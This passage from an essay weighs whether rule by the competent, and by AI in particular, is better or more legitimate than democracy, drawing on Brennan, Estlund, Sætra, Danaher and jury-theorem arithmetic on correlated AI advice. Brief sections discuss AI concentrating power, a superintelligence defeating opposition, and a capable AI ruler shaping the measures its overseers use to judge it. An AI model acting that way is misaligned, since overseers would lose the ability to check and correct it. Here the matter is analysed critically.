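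Brennan cites Bryan Caplan and Scott Althaus. Caplan compared the public's beliefs about the economy with those of economists and concluded that voters are systematically wrong about which policies serve their own ends. Althaus, using different data, found that well-informed citizens have systematically different political preferences from uninformed ones. Economists' beliefs are a reasonable standard for questions of cause and effect, such as what a tariff does to prices, but they are less useful for deciding how much a country should pay to protect a dying industry.

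Other evidence in the paper is harder to interpret. Brennan cites Andrew Healy's research as showing that voters punish incumbents for bad weather, but voters who do so after a storm may be judging the government's response. He also cites Diana Mutz and Drew Westen on partisanship and motivated reasoning among politically active citizens. If the people who know the most about politics are often the most partisan, an exam that selects for knowledge could make the electorate better informed but also more biased.

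### Ways to give knowledge more weight

The simplest scheme is a restricted franchise, in which people must pass an exam to vote. Brennan proposes one like a driving test, covering basic social science and the candidates. Anyone could qualify with enough effort, even a gifted three-year-old, so the exam could replace the voting age. Brennan concedes that it would fail some competent voters, such as a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows her well-informed sister. The party in power might also rig the questions. Since nobody knows how well such exams would work, Brennan suggests first trying one in a relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

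Plural voting gives everyone a vote and gives extra votes to those who pass a test, as Mill wanted. An expert veto, which Brennan discusses in *Against Democracy*, keeps elections and legislatures but adds a council of people who have passed a demanding exam. The council can block laws but cannot make them. That limits the damage it can do, but it also favors the status quo. If the imaginary town's council vetoed a plan to replace the lead pipes, residents would go on drinking water from them.

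One ingenious scheme is to estimate how the public would vote if it were informed. Everyone votes, answers a knowledge quiz and gives some personal details, such as age and income. Statisticians then work out how each group's informed members voted and apply the result to the whole group. Althaus used this kind of method to estimate the preferences of an "enlightened public" with the same demographic makeup as the United States.

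Suppose 1,000 citizens vote on a proposal. In Group A, 30 percent of the 500 uninformed members and 50 percent of the 100 informed members vote in favor. In Group B, 60 percent of the 200 uninformed members and 70 percent of the 200 informed members do. The proposal gets 150 + 50 + 120 + 140 = 460 votes, or 46 percent, and fails.

The enlightened estimate assumes that each group as a whole would split like its informed members. That gives 300 votes in favor from the 600 members of group A and 280 from the 400 members of group B, so the proposal passes with 580 votes, or 58 percent. If only the 300 informed citizens vote, 190 are in favor, or 63 percent.

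| Method | Support | Group B's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 46% | 40% |
| Two votes for each informed citizen | 50% | 46% |
| Enlightened estimate | 58% | 40% |
| Only informed citizens vote | 63% | 67% |

The restricted franchise gives the highest figure partly because it changes who is voting. Group B is two fifths of the population but two thirds of the informed, so its opinions count for more. The enlightened estimate removes this distortion by counting each group at its real share of the population. Plural voting produces a tie. Mill's cap limits each informed citizen to two votes here, because three each would give the 300 informed citizens 900 votes against 700 for everyone else. An expert veto would make no difference, since the proposal has already failed.

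The enlightened estimate has its own weakness, because it uses the 100 informed members of group A to estimate what the other 500 would think if they knew more. Each informed member therefore counts as six people. If 36 of the 100 favored the proposal instead of 50, the estimate would drop to 49.6 percent and the proposal would fail. These 100 people may also be unusual in ways that the personal details don't capture. Perhaps they learned about the issue because they already cared about it, or because they work in an industry that stands to gain. In that case the effect of their interests would be counted as an effect of their knowledge.

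Someone also has to write the quiz, and voters could not check the result by counting ballots, since more people voted against the proposal than for it.

### Replacing the expert with a machine

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, carries the argument over to AI. A technocracy, as Sætra uses the word, gives technical experts the power to choose policies while the public or its politicians choose the goals. The defense has three premises:

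1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first task of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

If all three premises are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra treats the last one as a hypothesis about the future and says the argument fails unless it comes true.

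Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin to separate the political question from the technical one. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. It far outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks a society could reasonably use the box and judge it by its results, much as politicians already rely on economists whose calculations they can't follow.

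One attraction of giving power to a machine is that it has no career or social class. Critics of rule by experts object that experts have prejudices and interests of their own, and Sætra argues that some of these objections are weaker against a machine. Research on human judgment gives this some support. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly about health and behavior, that compared experts' judgments with statistical formulas. The formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, and the experts in only a few. Philip Tetlock found that political experts grew more confident with expertise but no more accurate, and that simple extrapolation predicted events at least as well as they did.

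The evidence for the best-known example of human weakness is less secure. A study of Israeli parole judges found that they granted about 65 percent of requests just after a meal break and steadily fewer as the next break approached. Critics replied that the cases were not heard in random order and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, so hunger may explain much less than it first seemed to.

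A machine does not get tired, but Sætra acknowledges that AI can absorb bias from its training data and values from its makers, many of whom want to maximize profit. Putting an AI in power also partly puts in power the company that built it, a problem the magical box avoids only because nobody made it.

Sætra therefore requires that people decide democratically on society's basic values, that humans supervise the system, and that a backup exists in case it fails. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many machine learning models trained on normal behavior had problems when behavior changed. Sætra also thinks an AI technocracy could revive democracy, since citizens would argue about the kind of society they want and leave the technical detail to the machine.

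This division of labor is harder to maintain than it sounds, as the dispute over the lead pipes suggests. Unless citizens specify how much money a given gain in health is worth, the machine has to decide that itself, and if they do specify it, they have already made the hardest part of the decision.

Arandjelović (2021), in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, rejects the division between aims and means and wants AI to help replace democracy. Arandjelović points out that nobody proposes a popular vote on whether to approve a drug, even though the decision affects everyone. But drug regulators work toward a mostly settled aim, using trials that test whether the drug works. Arandjelović admits that science cannot settle how to trade the cost of building materials against the safety of future residents, and concludes that such questions need years of philosophical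 training, which most voters lack. This comes close to Plato's view that there are experts on what to aim for as well as how to achieve it. The argument needs some evidence that philosophers with such training make better choices.

### How good is AI's judgment?

Sætra's main example of AI making policy is the AI Economist, a system whose tax designs raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy. The result is evidence that a machine can search a huge number of tax schedules for one that meets a stated goal, but the schedule might not work on real taxpayers, who may respond in ways the simulation leaves out.

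A more recent study, *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applies a similar approach to allocating public health resources in Thailand. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and the "safe" kind also keeps it within set limits. The study concludes that such systems can outperform traditional approaches to complex social problems. Its system shows officials the trade-offs between competing aims instead of combining them into a single score, so officials decide how much efficiency to give up for equity. The study also cautions that better performance does not make an algorithm's rule legitimate, and it recommends combining the system with human judgment. It supports Sætra's claim about finding good policies, but not the claim that AI should enact them.

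AI does worse on judgments that are hard to check. A science ministry has to decide which research to fund years before anyone knows what was worth funding. *TastyBench* found that leading models were quite bad at predicting, from summaries, which of two papers would gain citations faster. The paper suggests that citations may be a poor proxy for good research, so the result may partly reflect how papers become popular.

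*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion instead. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test included 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' preference 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The model got about 55 pairs right, where random guessing would get 46, and a gap of that size is close to what chance alone could produce.

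This score may understate what the model can do. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would score lower where it disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues chose this measure because judgments of research ideas are hard to verify in any other way.

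Much of government involves the same difficulty. The town's water authority can check the AI's forecast of which pipes will burst by waiting for winter, and if the AI beats the engineers several years running, there is a good case for following its forecasts. The authority cannot check a twenty-year plan for the lead pipes this way, because the town will carry out only one plan and never see how the others would have turned out. Sætra's proposal to judge the machine by its results therefore works best for forecasts and other decisions with quick, visible outcomes. For the long plans, where a mistake would do the town the most harm, residents would have to trust the machine without the record of success that justified using the magical box.

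## What are the moral objections, and do they still hold when the ruler is a machine?

Residents who cannot check a twenty-year plan for their lead pipes have a practical reason to distrust the machine that wrote it. Many critics of epistocracy go further and argue that even a perfect record would not give anyone the right to impose the plan. Most of these critics had human experts in mind. Donahue contends that the most popular objections do not apply to rule by an AI, and proposes a new one that does. Donahue is only partly right about the existing objections. A machine has no social class to bias it and no higher social rank than its subjects, but somebody made it, and its subjects may be unable to follow its reasoning.

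### Knowing best and being boss

Estlund calls the step from "these people know best" to "these people should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with Bryan Caplan, he considers the obvious justification for this step, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Catholics would then have a right to rule if Catholicism is correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would need to decide whether it is. Estlund thinks the argument is no better with economists instead.

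Estlund's own principle is that political authority needs a justification that nobody has a "qualified" reason to reject. *Why Not Epistocracy?* (Estlund, 2003) explains that an objection can be mistaken and still qualify. For example, someone who denies that the pope has special moral knowledge is neither crazy nor vicious, even if the pope does have it. "This arrangement does not make me king" doesn't qualify, and neither does a complaint that it gives too much power to the fairies. Estlund leaves the boundary between qualified and unqualified objections largely open, which is a weakness because most real disputes fall near it.

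Brennan designed his competence principle to avoid the expert/boss fallacy. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians he illustrates it with his sister-in-law, a dietitian, who knows better than he does what he should eat but may not force him to eat it. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement too. A democrat can reply that equal voting, unlike extra votes for graduates, does not require anyone to accept that their neighbors are wiser. But an informed citizen might also reasonably object to being outvoted by people who know nothing about the matter. The reply therefore works only if equality is the default and anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify doing so.

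Putting an AI in the expert's place weakens Estlund's objection on questions that events can settle. If the AI's forecasts of burst pipes beat the engineers' for ten winters, no resident can reasonably deny that it is the better forecaster. But residents can reasonably reject the claim that the AI knows how much lead exposure is worth tolerating for a lower water bill, just as they can reasonably reject the pope's moral authority, because that is a question about aims. The objection holds even if the AI is right, since Estlund's argument already allows that the Catholics might be right.

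The AI does threaten an older defense of rule by many people. Aristotle thought that even the wisest person would decide better by deliberating with others, just as the best few students in a class would do better on a test together than the best student would alone. Estlund notes that Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would do more harm than good, and thought such a person ought to rule. The exception fits hardly any human, but an AI that decides better than any group of humans comes close to it, though it might still decide better with human advice.

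### The people who pass the test

The demographic objection is that although education improves political judgment, educated people may also be more likely to have other traits that worsen it, which could cancel the benefit. In the American South, for example, literacy tests kept many poor Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The resulting electorate could read but knew less about how the poor lived.

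An epistocrat could respond by choosing a sample of educated people that matches the whole population by race, class and gender. Estlund imagines a doubter who then asks about religion and sexual orientation, which the epistocrat can also correct for. But the doubter may also suspect that the educated include unusually many racists, which no survey could reliably detect, or that they share some damaging trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund argues that these suspicions are reasonable given the history of privileged groups, and that a reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat the scheme, whether or not it is true.

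In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan separates the complaint that a skewed electorate is unfair from the complaint that it will harm the disadvantaged. He replies to the first that a concern for fair procedures does not lead to equal universal suffrage, and to the second that some forms of epistocracy avoid the harm. The enlightened estimate, which counts each group at its real share of the population, may be one of these forms. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025), argues that the reasoning behind the objection also applies to democracy. If an unnoticed trait could spoil the judgment of the educated, one could presumably spoil the majority's too. This seems a good reply to Estlund's most speculative doubt, but not to the objection based on literacy tests, where everyone knew which group the tests excluded.

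A related objection is that rulers who are well informed but similar to one another don't know what less informed citizens want. Gibbons (2022) attributes it to María Pía Méndez in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*. An AI could do much better, since it could in principle ask every resident about the pipes and remember every answer.

An AI can absorb bias from its training data, so the demographic objection still applies in a different form. Lechterman suggests in *The Perfect Politician* that a smart enough system would read the critics of this bias and correct for it. That may be optimistic, because a system with skewed judgment might also misjudge the critics. However, a town can test a model in ways it cannot test voters, for example by submitting the same appeal against a water bill twice, changing only the name and the street, and comparing the answers. If a bias goes undetected,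 a single model repeats it in every decision, whereas the biases of many officials may partly offset one another.

### Power over equals

Christiano and Kolodny object to unequal power itself, whatever decisions it produces. Estlund makes a similar point in a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote. A voter in the minority under majority rule has to obey the majority on that one decision but may be in the majority next time, whereas under epistocracy the same people rule the others permanently.

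An epistocrat can reply that elected legislators also have far more power than their constituents. Landa and Pevnick argue that even if Estlund's point is a compelling defense of direct democracy, representative democracy is different. Estlund himself was unsure whether he wanted to reject the extra voting power of legislators and judges. Democrats' best answer is probably that voters can vote a legislator out of office but could not take away a graduate's second vote.

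Replacing the experts with an AI weakens the objection about social hierarchy more than any other. Lechterman points out that an AI ruler would not live among its subjects or enjoy social privileges, so nobody would have to look up to a neighbor. The mayor would have no more power than the street sweeper. But people would still have to enforce the AI's decisions, for example by shutting off water to households that disobeyed, and others would maintain the system. These staff would bring back some human hierarchy.

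Pettit's objection to domination may be harder to answer. A river that floods a town doesn't dominate it, because the river can't choose to do otherwise, but an AI ruler could have issued different orders. Rost argues that even a benevolent AI would dominate overseers far less capable than itself. The usual remedies, replacing officials or narrowing their mandates, don't address this gap in ability. Rost concludes that the problem needs new political theory, not just better institutions. The argument is weaker for a system that a council can easily switch off and do without.

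### Decisions nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. If both claims are true, this reliance threatens legitimacy.

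One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse that puts goods wherever there is space, so books might sit next to kettles. The workers know the system is meant to save space and time, but they can't find the goods without directions from the software. Danaher thinks knowing a system's general purpose isn't enough for public decisions. Taxpayers who face an audit should be able to examine the factors that led the software to choose them, because the state is using force against them.

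Danaher takes the case for algorithms seriously. They can catch tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they can protect minorities from the hidden biases of officials. Since Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, he has to weigh a loss of understanding against these gains. Human review may not restore the understanding, because courts would depend on specialists to explain the software. Those specialists would become the new epistocrats, so supervision would bring back the original problem, which replacing experts with a machine had made worse.

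Rost distinguishes two reasons people might be unable to follow a ruler's reasoning. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it, and incomprehensible when they couldn't understand it even with full access. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, was opaque because its developer kept the details as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it but required warnings about its limits. Disclosure could have solved the opacity of COMPAS, but Rost thinks it could not make a superintelligent ruler comprehensible, because the ruler's advantage would come from thinking in ways that humans can't.

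That last inference does not always hold, because people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves, such as the solution to a crossword. An AI might discover a pipe plan that no engineer would have thought of and still give reasons for it that the council can follow. Rost's argument applies best to plans that weigh thousands of effects at once, because any short explanation would leave out most of what made the plan good.

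Rost also considers the objection that these standards come from democratic theory, so an AI ruler is bound to fail them. Rost answers that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the same standards. Central banks, for example, do well on accountability. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between institutions, but it doesn't give someone who cares only about results a reason to adopt them.

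### Whoever sets the objective

Rule by AI may really be rule by whoever chooses the AI's goals. Danaher considers whether the programmers of an algocracy are its real rulers, and answers that the system may grow beyond even their understanding. If it doesn't, algocracy is epistocracy with programmers in charge. Tech Policy Press' *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* similarly objects that a few people at a few companies now decide whether to build AI of general human ability at all. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson warns that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power on an unprecedented scale.

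An epistocrat's natural reply is to let the public set the objective, as Sætra proposes. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines this reply (alignment means making an AI act on chosen values). It argues that a democratic process for choosing the values needs rules of its own, which some of the people affected could reasonably reject. Minimal rules would attract fewer objections but would settle too little to guide an AI. The paper also suggests that an AI's values are not imposed on people who can choose among several AIs with different values. That might work for personal assistants, but residents can't each choose the AI that sets their town's water price.

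Machines make the objection from control stronger. A council of experts has many members, any of whom might refuse an improper order or report it to a newspaper. Someone with access to an AI could change its objective without persuading anyone. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on an online forum, claims that even an aligned superintelligence could defeat any opposition. A reader replied that this assumes one actor gains uncontested control, while dozens of serious actors are competing. The reader added that overwhelming military superiority did not give the United States stable control of Vietnam or Afghanistan. But competition between companies and countries doesn't help the residents of a town whose council has handed its decisions to a single system.

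### Deference without conditions

Revel and Pénigaud argue that legitimate authority rests on conditional authorization among people who are roughly equal. Voters can recognize that a minister knows more than they do and still dismiss the minister. If they believe an AI is superintelligent, they no longer consider themselves qualified to resist its judgment, so their authorization becomes unconditional. Revel and Pénigaud think this would also damage people's self-respect, which depends partly on believing that their claims deserve a hearing.

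Deferring unconditionally to an AI can look rational. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes AI preemptionism, the view that users should replace their own reasons with the output of an AI that reliably outperforms them. Suppose the town's AI is right on 99 percent of yes-or-no questions, a well-informed resident is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 20.6 percent of the time. The AI is right in 19.8 / 20.6, or about 96 percent, of those disagreements, so a single disagreement gives the resident very little reason to overrule it.

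The resident learns more from a series of disagreements. If the AI deteriorates until it is right only 70 percent of the time, the two will disagree in 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 38 percent of cases. Seeing about 38 disagreements in a hundred decisions, instead of 21, is a good reason to investigate. So people can defer to the AI on every decision and still keep their deference conditional, as long as they form their own opinions before they see its answers. This stops working when the questions are so hard that residents can only guess, because someone who is right half the time disagrees with the AI half the time, however accurate it is.

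People may also believe in an AI's superiority more than the evidence warrants. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that when a chatbot displays step-by-step reasoning, people tend to see it as humanlike and superior, and defer to it. It contrasts this with a calculator, which people can reasonably trust because they know what it can and cannot do. Few voters know as much about a chatbot's limits. Human experts can also impress people with confident explanations, but an AI can produce them for everyone, on any subject, at any time.

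### The perfect politician

Some people already want AI politicians. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain. In 2018 a chatbot called Alisa ran against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency.

Lechterman opposes electing such chatbots because politicians do much more than answer questions and vote. They also negotiate compromises, manage staff and meet people with competing interests. But Lechterman concedes that a more advanced AI might do all of this better than most humans, so the objection will weaken as AI improves. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a personal bot to negotiate laws with other citizens' bots. Lechterman replies that politicians do more than process preferences, and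 that the plan leaves out public debate, in which people test and change their views.

Lechterman explores what is valuable about democracy besides its results by imagining an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitized and rules by its own judgment of justice. It considers what citizens want but doesn't have to obey them. Anyone who values democracy only for its results would have a moral obligation to hand over power if the algocrat could reliably do better. The argument from social equality might fail too, because the algocrat is not a social superior. The remaining objection is that people ruled by the algocrat could not see their society as their own creation, and so might reasonably feel alienated from it.

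Lechterman admits that it's unclear how much weight this objection has, and that many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. Another difficulty is that many citizens of democracies already live under laws they voted against, and one vote in a national election gives a person very little influence over those laws. Defenders of democracy can answer that the losers had a chance to persuade the winners and will have another. *The classical key to the AI revolution*, in Engelsberg Ideas, argues that even if an AI could identify citizens' judgments, nothing would ensure that they had formed those judgments in open debate, and that democracy also requires citizens to make the decision together and answer for it. This suggests that people lose more when a machine takes over a question they have been arguing about than one they have ignored.

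### A people's moral record

Donahue argues that every form of epistocracy is flawed because it does not give a people, as a collective, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals could still keep promises and help their neighbors under AI rule. But if one country abolished slavery after decades of public argument, and an AI abolished it overnight in another, only the first country's people could claim abolition as their own achievement.

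The objection that people should govern themselves gets stronger as the AI improves, unlike most of the older objections, because a better AI leaves people with less reason to decide anything for themselves. It doesn't depend on the AI being biased, secretive or under someone's control. It also explains why advice is acceptable. People who listen to good advice and then act on it have still done something themselves, just as a student who solves a problem with a tutor's help has.

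The most serious difficulty is that some people suffer while others work toward the achievement. During the decades of argument in the first country, people remained enslaved, and they could fairly say that their freedom mattered more than their neighbors' moral record. Children who drink leaded water while the town's residents debate what to do could fairly make a similar complaint. An achievement objection to AI rule therefore seems weakest where delay does the most harm, although those are often the cases where the achievement would be greatest.

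Donahue could reply that people need only an "adequate" opportunity for achievement, not every possible one. That is plausible, but the objection would then apply only to handing over everything. A people could let an AI run its water system and still decide questions such as war, punishment and who counts as a citizen. Most countries would still have plenty of opportunities for achievement.

It is also unclear when an achievement belongs to a people. Parliaments and courts usually make the decisions that countries are proud of, and some citizens oppose them throughout. If voters can achieve something by electing a parliament, perhaps they can also achieve something by choosing an AI and telling it to end an injustice. The two cases differ, since members of parliament are citizens who have to respond to public arguments, while an AI could act without anyone being persuaded. But the difference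 is one of degree, so the claim about every form of epistocracy is hard to defend. Under Mill's plural voting, everyone votes and the educated cannot outvote everyone else. A country that abolished slavery that way would surely deserve some credit.

### If the machine were never wrong

Imagining an AI that always decides correctly separates objections about its errors from objections about its power.

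| Objection | Effect of replacing experts with an AI | If the AI were always right |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise does not confer authority | Weaker on forecasts, unchanged on aims | Survives |
| The knowledgeable are a skewed group | Easier to test, but one bias can affect every decision | Fails as a prediction of bad decisions; reasonable suspicion may remain |
| Unequal power is wrong in itself | Much weaker between citizens, but domination remains | Survives as an objection to domination |
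| People cannot follow or take part in decisions | Stronger | Survives |
| Whoever sets the objective rules | Stronger | The fear of bad aims disappears; the power to change them remains |
| Deference becomes unconditional | Stronger | No longer dangerous, but may still harm self-respect |
| People are alienated from their laws | Stronger | Survives |
| A people loses its moral record | Stronger when the AI decides everything | Survives |

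Donahue is therefore right that AI rule avoids much of the demographic and social-equality objections, but Estlund's acceptability test still applies. An AI can be right without people knowing that it is. If every reasonable resident knew that the AI was never wrong, even about aims, Estlund's objection would lose most of its force, because no reasonable person could reject the AI's claim to know best. The objections from participation, domination and moral achievement would remain.

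No actual public could easily gain that knowledge. Raz's account of authority requires people to know less, since they need only judge whether following an authority serves them well, not understand its reasoning. But Rost replies that a ruler far more capable than its subjects could influence the measures they use to judge it. They would then need to know whether those measures still captured what they cared about, and the AI might be the only one able to tell them.

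## Do more competent rulers govern better than elected ones?

The moral case against rule by the most competent is easier to accept if they would not govern much better than elected rulers. Defenders of epistocracy assume they would. Mathematics can show how well many mediocre judges decide together, but finding out what happens when able people hold office takes evidence.

### Many mediocre judges

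Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority in a large group of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than not, and almost certain to be wrong if each is wrong more often than not.

The probability that exactly k of n voters are right is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is each voter's chance of being right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters from n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right. When each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right about 99.9 percent of the time, more often than an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 48 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right about 10 percent of the time, and the group would do much better to let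 a randomly chosen member decide. Democrats and epistocrats can therefore both cite the theorem, depending on whether they think voters are right more than half the time.

Real voters' judgments are not independent, even if they vote in secret and never discuss politics. Voters share evidence, language and ways of thinking, so their errors are correlated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). For example, if the town's only newspaper misreports the lead readings, it misleads all its readers.

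Suppose the evidence is sound on 70 percent of questions, where each voter is right 62 percent of the time, and misleading on the other 30 percent, where each is right 38 percent of the time. Each voter is still right about 55 percent of the time overall. But a majority of 1,001 voters will be right on nearly every question with sound evidence and wrong on nearly every question with misleading evidence, so it is right about 70 percent of the time. Adding a million voters wouldn't help. An expert who is right 75 percent of the time would be much less accurate than the independent electorate but more accurate than this one. The encyclopedia rejects the idea that huge electorates are infallible and thinks the theorem is better read as saying that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

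The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Tap water either exceeds the legal limit for lead or it doesn't, so residents' votes on that can be right or wrong. If they disagree about what to do because some care more about low bills, the vote combines preferences, and the theorem doesn't show how well it does so.

### When everyone asks the same AI

If the 1,001 independent voters all follow an AI adviser that is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right exactly when the AI is. Each voter's accuracy rises from 55 to 80 percent, but the majority's falls from 99.9 to 80 percent.

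Much less deference can do most of this damage. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, uses a standard model in which voters copy an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise rely on their own judgment. With the AI as the leader, the model gives these results:

| Chance that each voter copies the AI | Majority right when the AI is right | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right overall |
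|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | nearly 100% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 38% | 88% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | under 0.1% | 80% |

The majority collapses because, when the AI is wrong, voters who copy it with probability c are right only 0.55 × (1 − c) of the time. This falls below one half once c passes 1/11, or about 9 percent. Karge gives a general version of this threshold and shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is c². At the threshold, that correlation is less than 0.01, which a survey could easily miss.

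Well over 9 percent of US adults used AI to learn about the 2026 midterms or planned to, but asking a chatbot a question is very different from voting as it suggests.

Shared advice also does less harm to voters who already share their errors. The electorate that was right 70 percent of the time would improve to 80 percent by copying the AI. So whether a common adviser would harm voters depends on how independent they were beforehand, which is hard to measure.

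Consulting different AIs probably wouldn't help voters avoid the problem much, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

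Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), converts n sources with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones. For these three models it gives 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated prediction market, the ten were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

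Some of this agreement may come from how hard the questions are. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that claims of excessive agreement depend on the baseline, since two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often agree even if neither depends on the other. This helps explain why models agree, but it matters less for voters, because shared errors don't cancel out, whatever their cause.

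Spiro also tested whether AI had influenced human forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but no further than the crowd's general movement toward the truth would explain. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy the models, whereas most voters have less practice at forecasting.

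A council that consults several AIs also has to interpret their disagreements. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61 percent of the time. Dissent is therefore normal in a good panel, and unanimity is reassuring only if the advisers are independent. Three independent advisers that are each wrong 20 percent of the time will all be wrong together 0.8 percent of the time, but three near-copies will all be wrong together close to 20 percent of the time.

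### Does diversity beat ability?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) defends rule by the many in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. She argues that groups solve problems well mainly because their members think differently, and that including more people is a good way to get more ways of thinking. This argument doesn't require thousands of voters. In the film *Twelve Angry Men*, for example, one juror's doubts start a discussion that leads the others from the wrong verdict to the right one. Her argument relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarized as "diversity trumps ability".

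An example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how the theorem works. A town has four pipe plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. An engineer can turn plan 1 into plan 2 and plan 3 into plan 4, but can't improve plan 2. A bus driver can only turn plan 2 into plan 3. From a random starting plan, the engineer working alone ends with 3 points on average and the driver with 2.75. But if they start from plan 1, two identical engineers get stuck at plan 2, while an engineer and a driver taking turns reach plan 4.

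In the theorem, the team of top performers is made up of copies of the best problem solver, like the two engineers. The team drawn at random from a large pool contains every kind of solver, including the engineer.

Romaniega objects that Hong and Page's assumptions nearly guarantee their result that diversity trumps ability. They assume an unlimited supply of copies of each solver, agreement among all solvers about which plans are better, and, for every plan except the best, a solver who can improve it. A large random team then always finds the best plan and agrees on it unanimously, which doesn't usually happen in politics. Romaniega derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, from assumptions meant to be more realistic. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, had earlier called Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed. *Diversity, Ability,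 and Democracy* (2017) defends them, arguing that Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, but accepts that her point about random selection is valuable.

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* raises the narrower problem that the theorem's assumptions can never all hold when there are only two options, so the theorem does not apply to yes-or-no referendums. The theorem assumes that no individual always finds the best option, but with only two, anyone who can improve on the worse option will always find the better one. If nobody can improve on the worse option, the theorem's diversity assumption fails instead.

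The assumption that everyone ranks the plans alike seems the most damaging to Landemore's argument. Residents who disagree about how much to pay for safer pipes will rank the plans differently, so the driver may regard the engineer's improvement as a mistake. Landemore also admits that when voters share a prejudice, a majority can make a worse decision than one person would. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* offers a different model of why diversity helps, but still concludes that diversity alone can't show democracy to be better than every alternative. It finds that selecting citizens at random would achieve the benefits of diversity better than elections or epistocracy.

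Part of Landemore's argument still holds. Experts with the same training tend to get stuck in the same places, and so do copies of the same AI. That is a good reason to put a bus driver on the pipe committee, but a weaker reason to give everyone a vote, since the council could appoint the driver.

### Do voters choose able leaders, and do able leaders do better?

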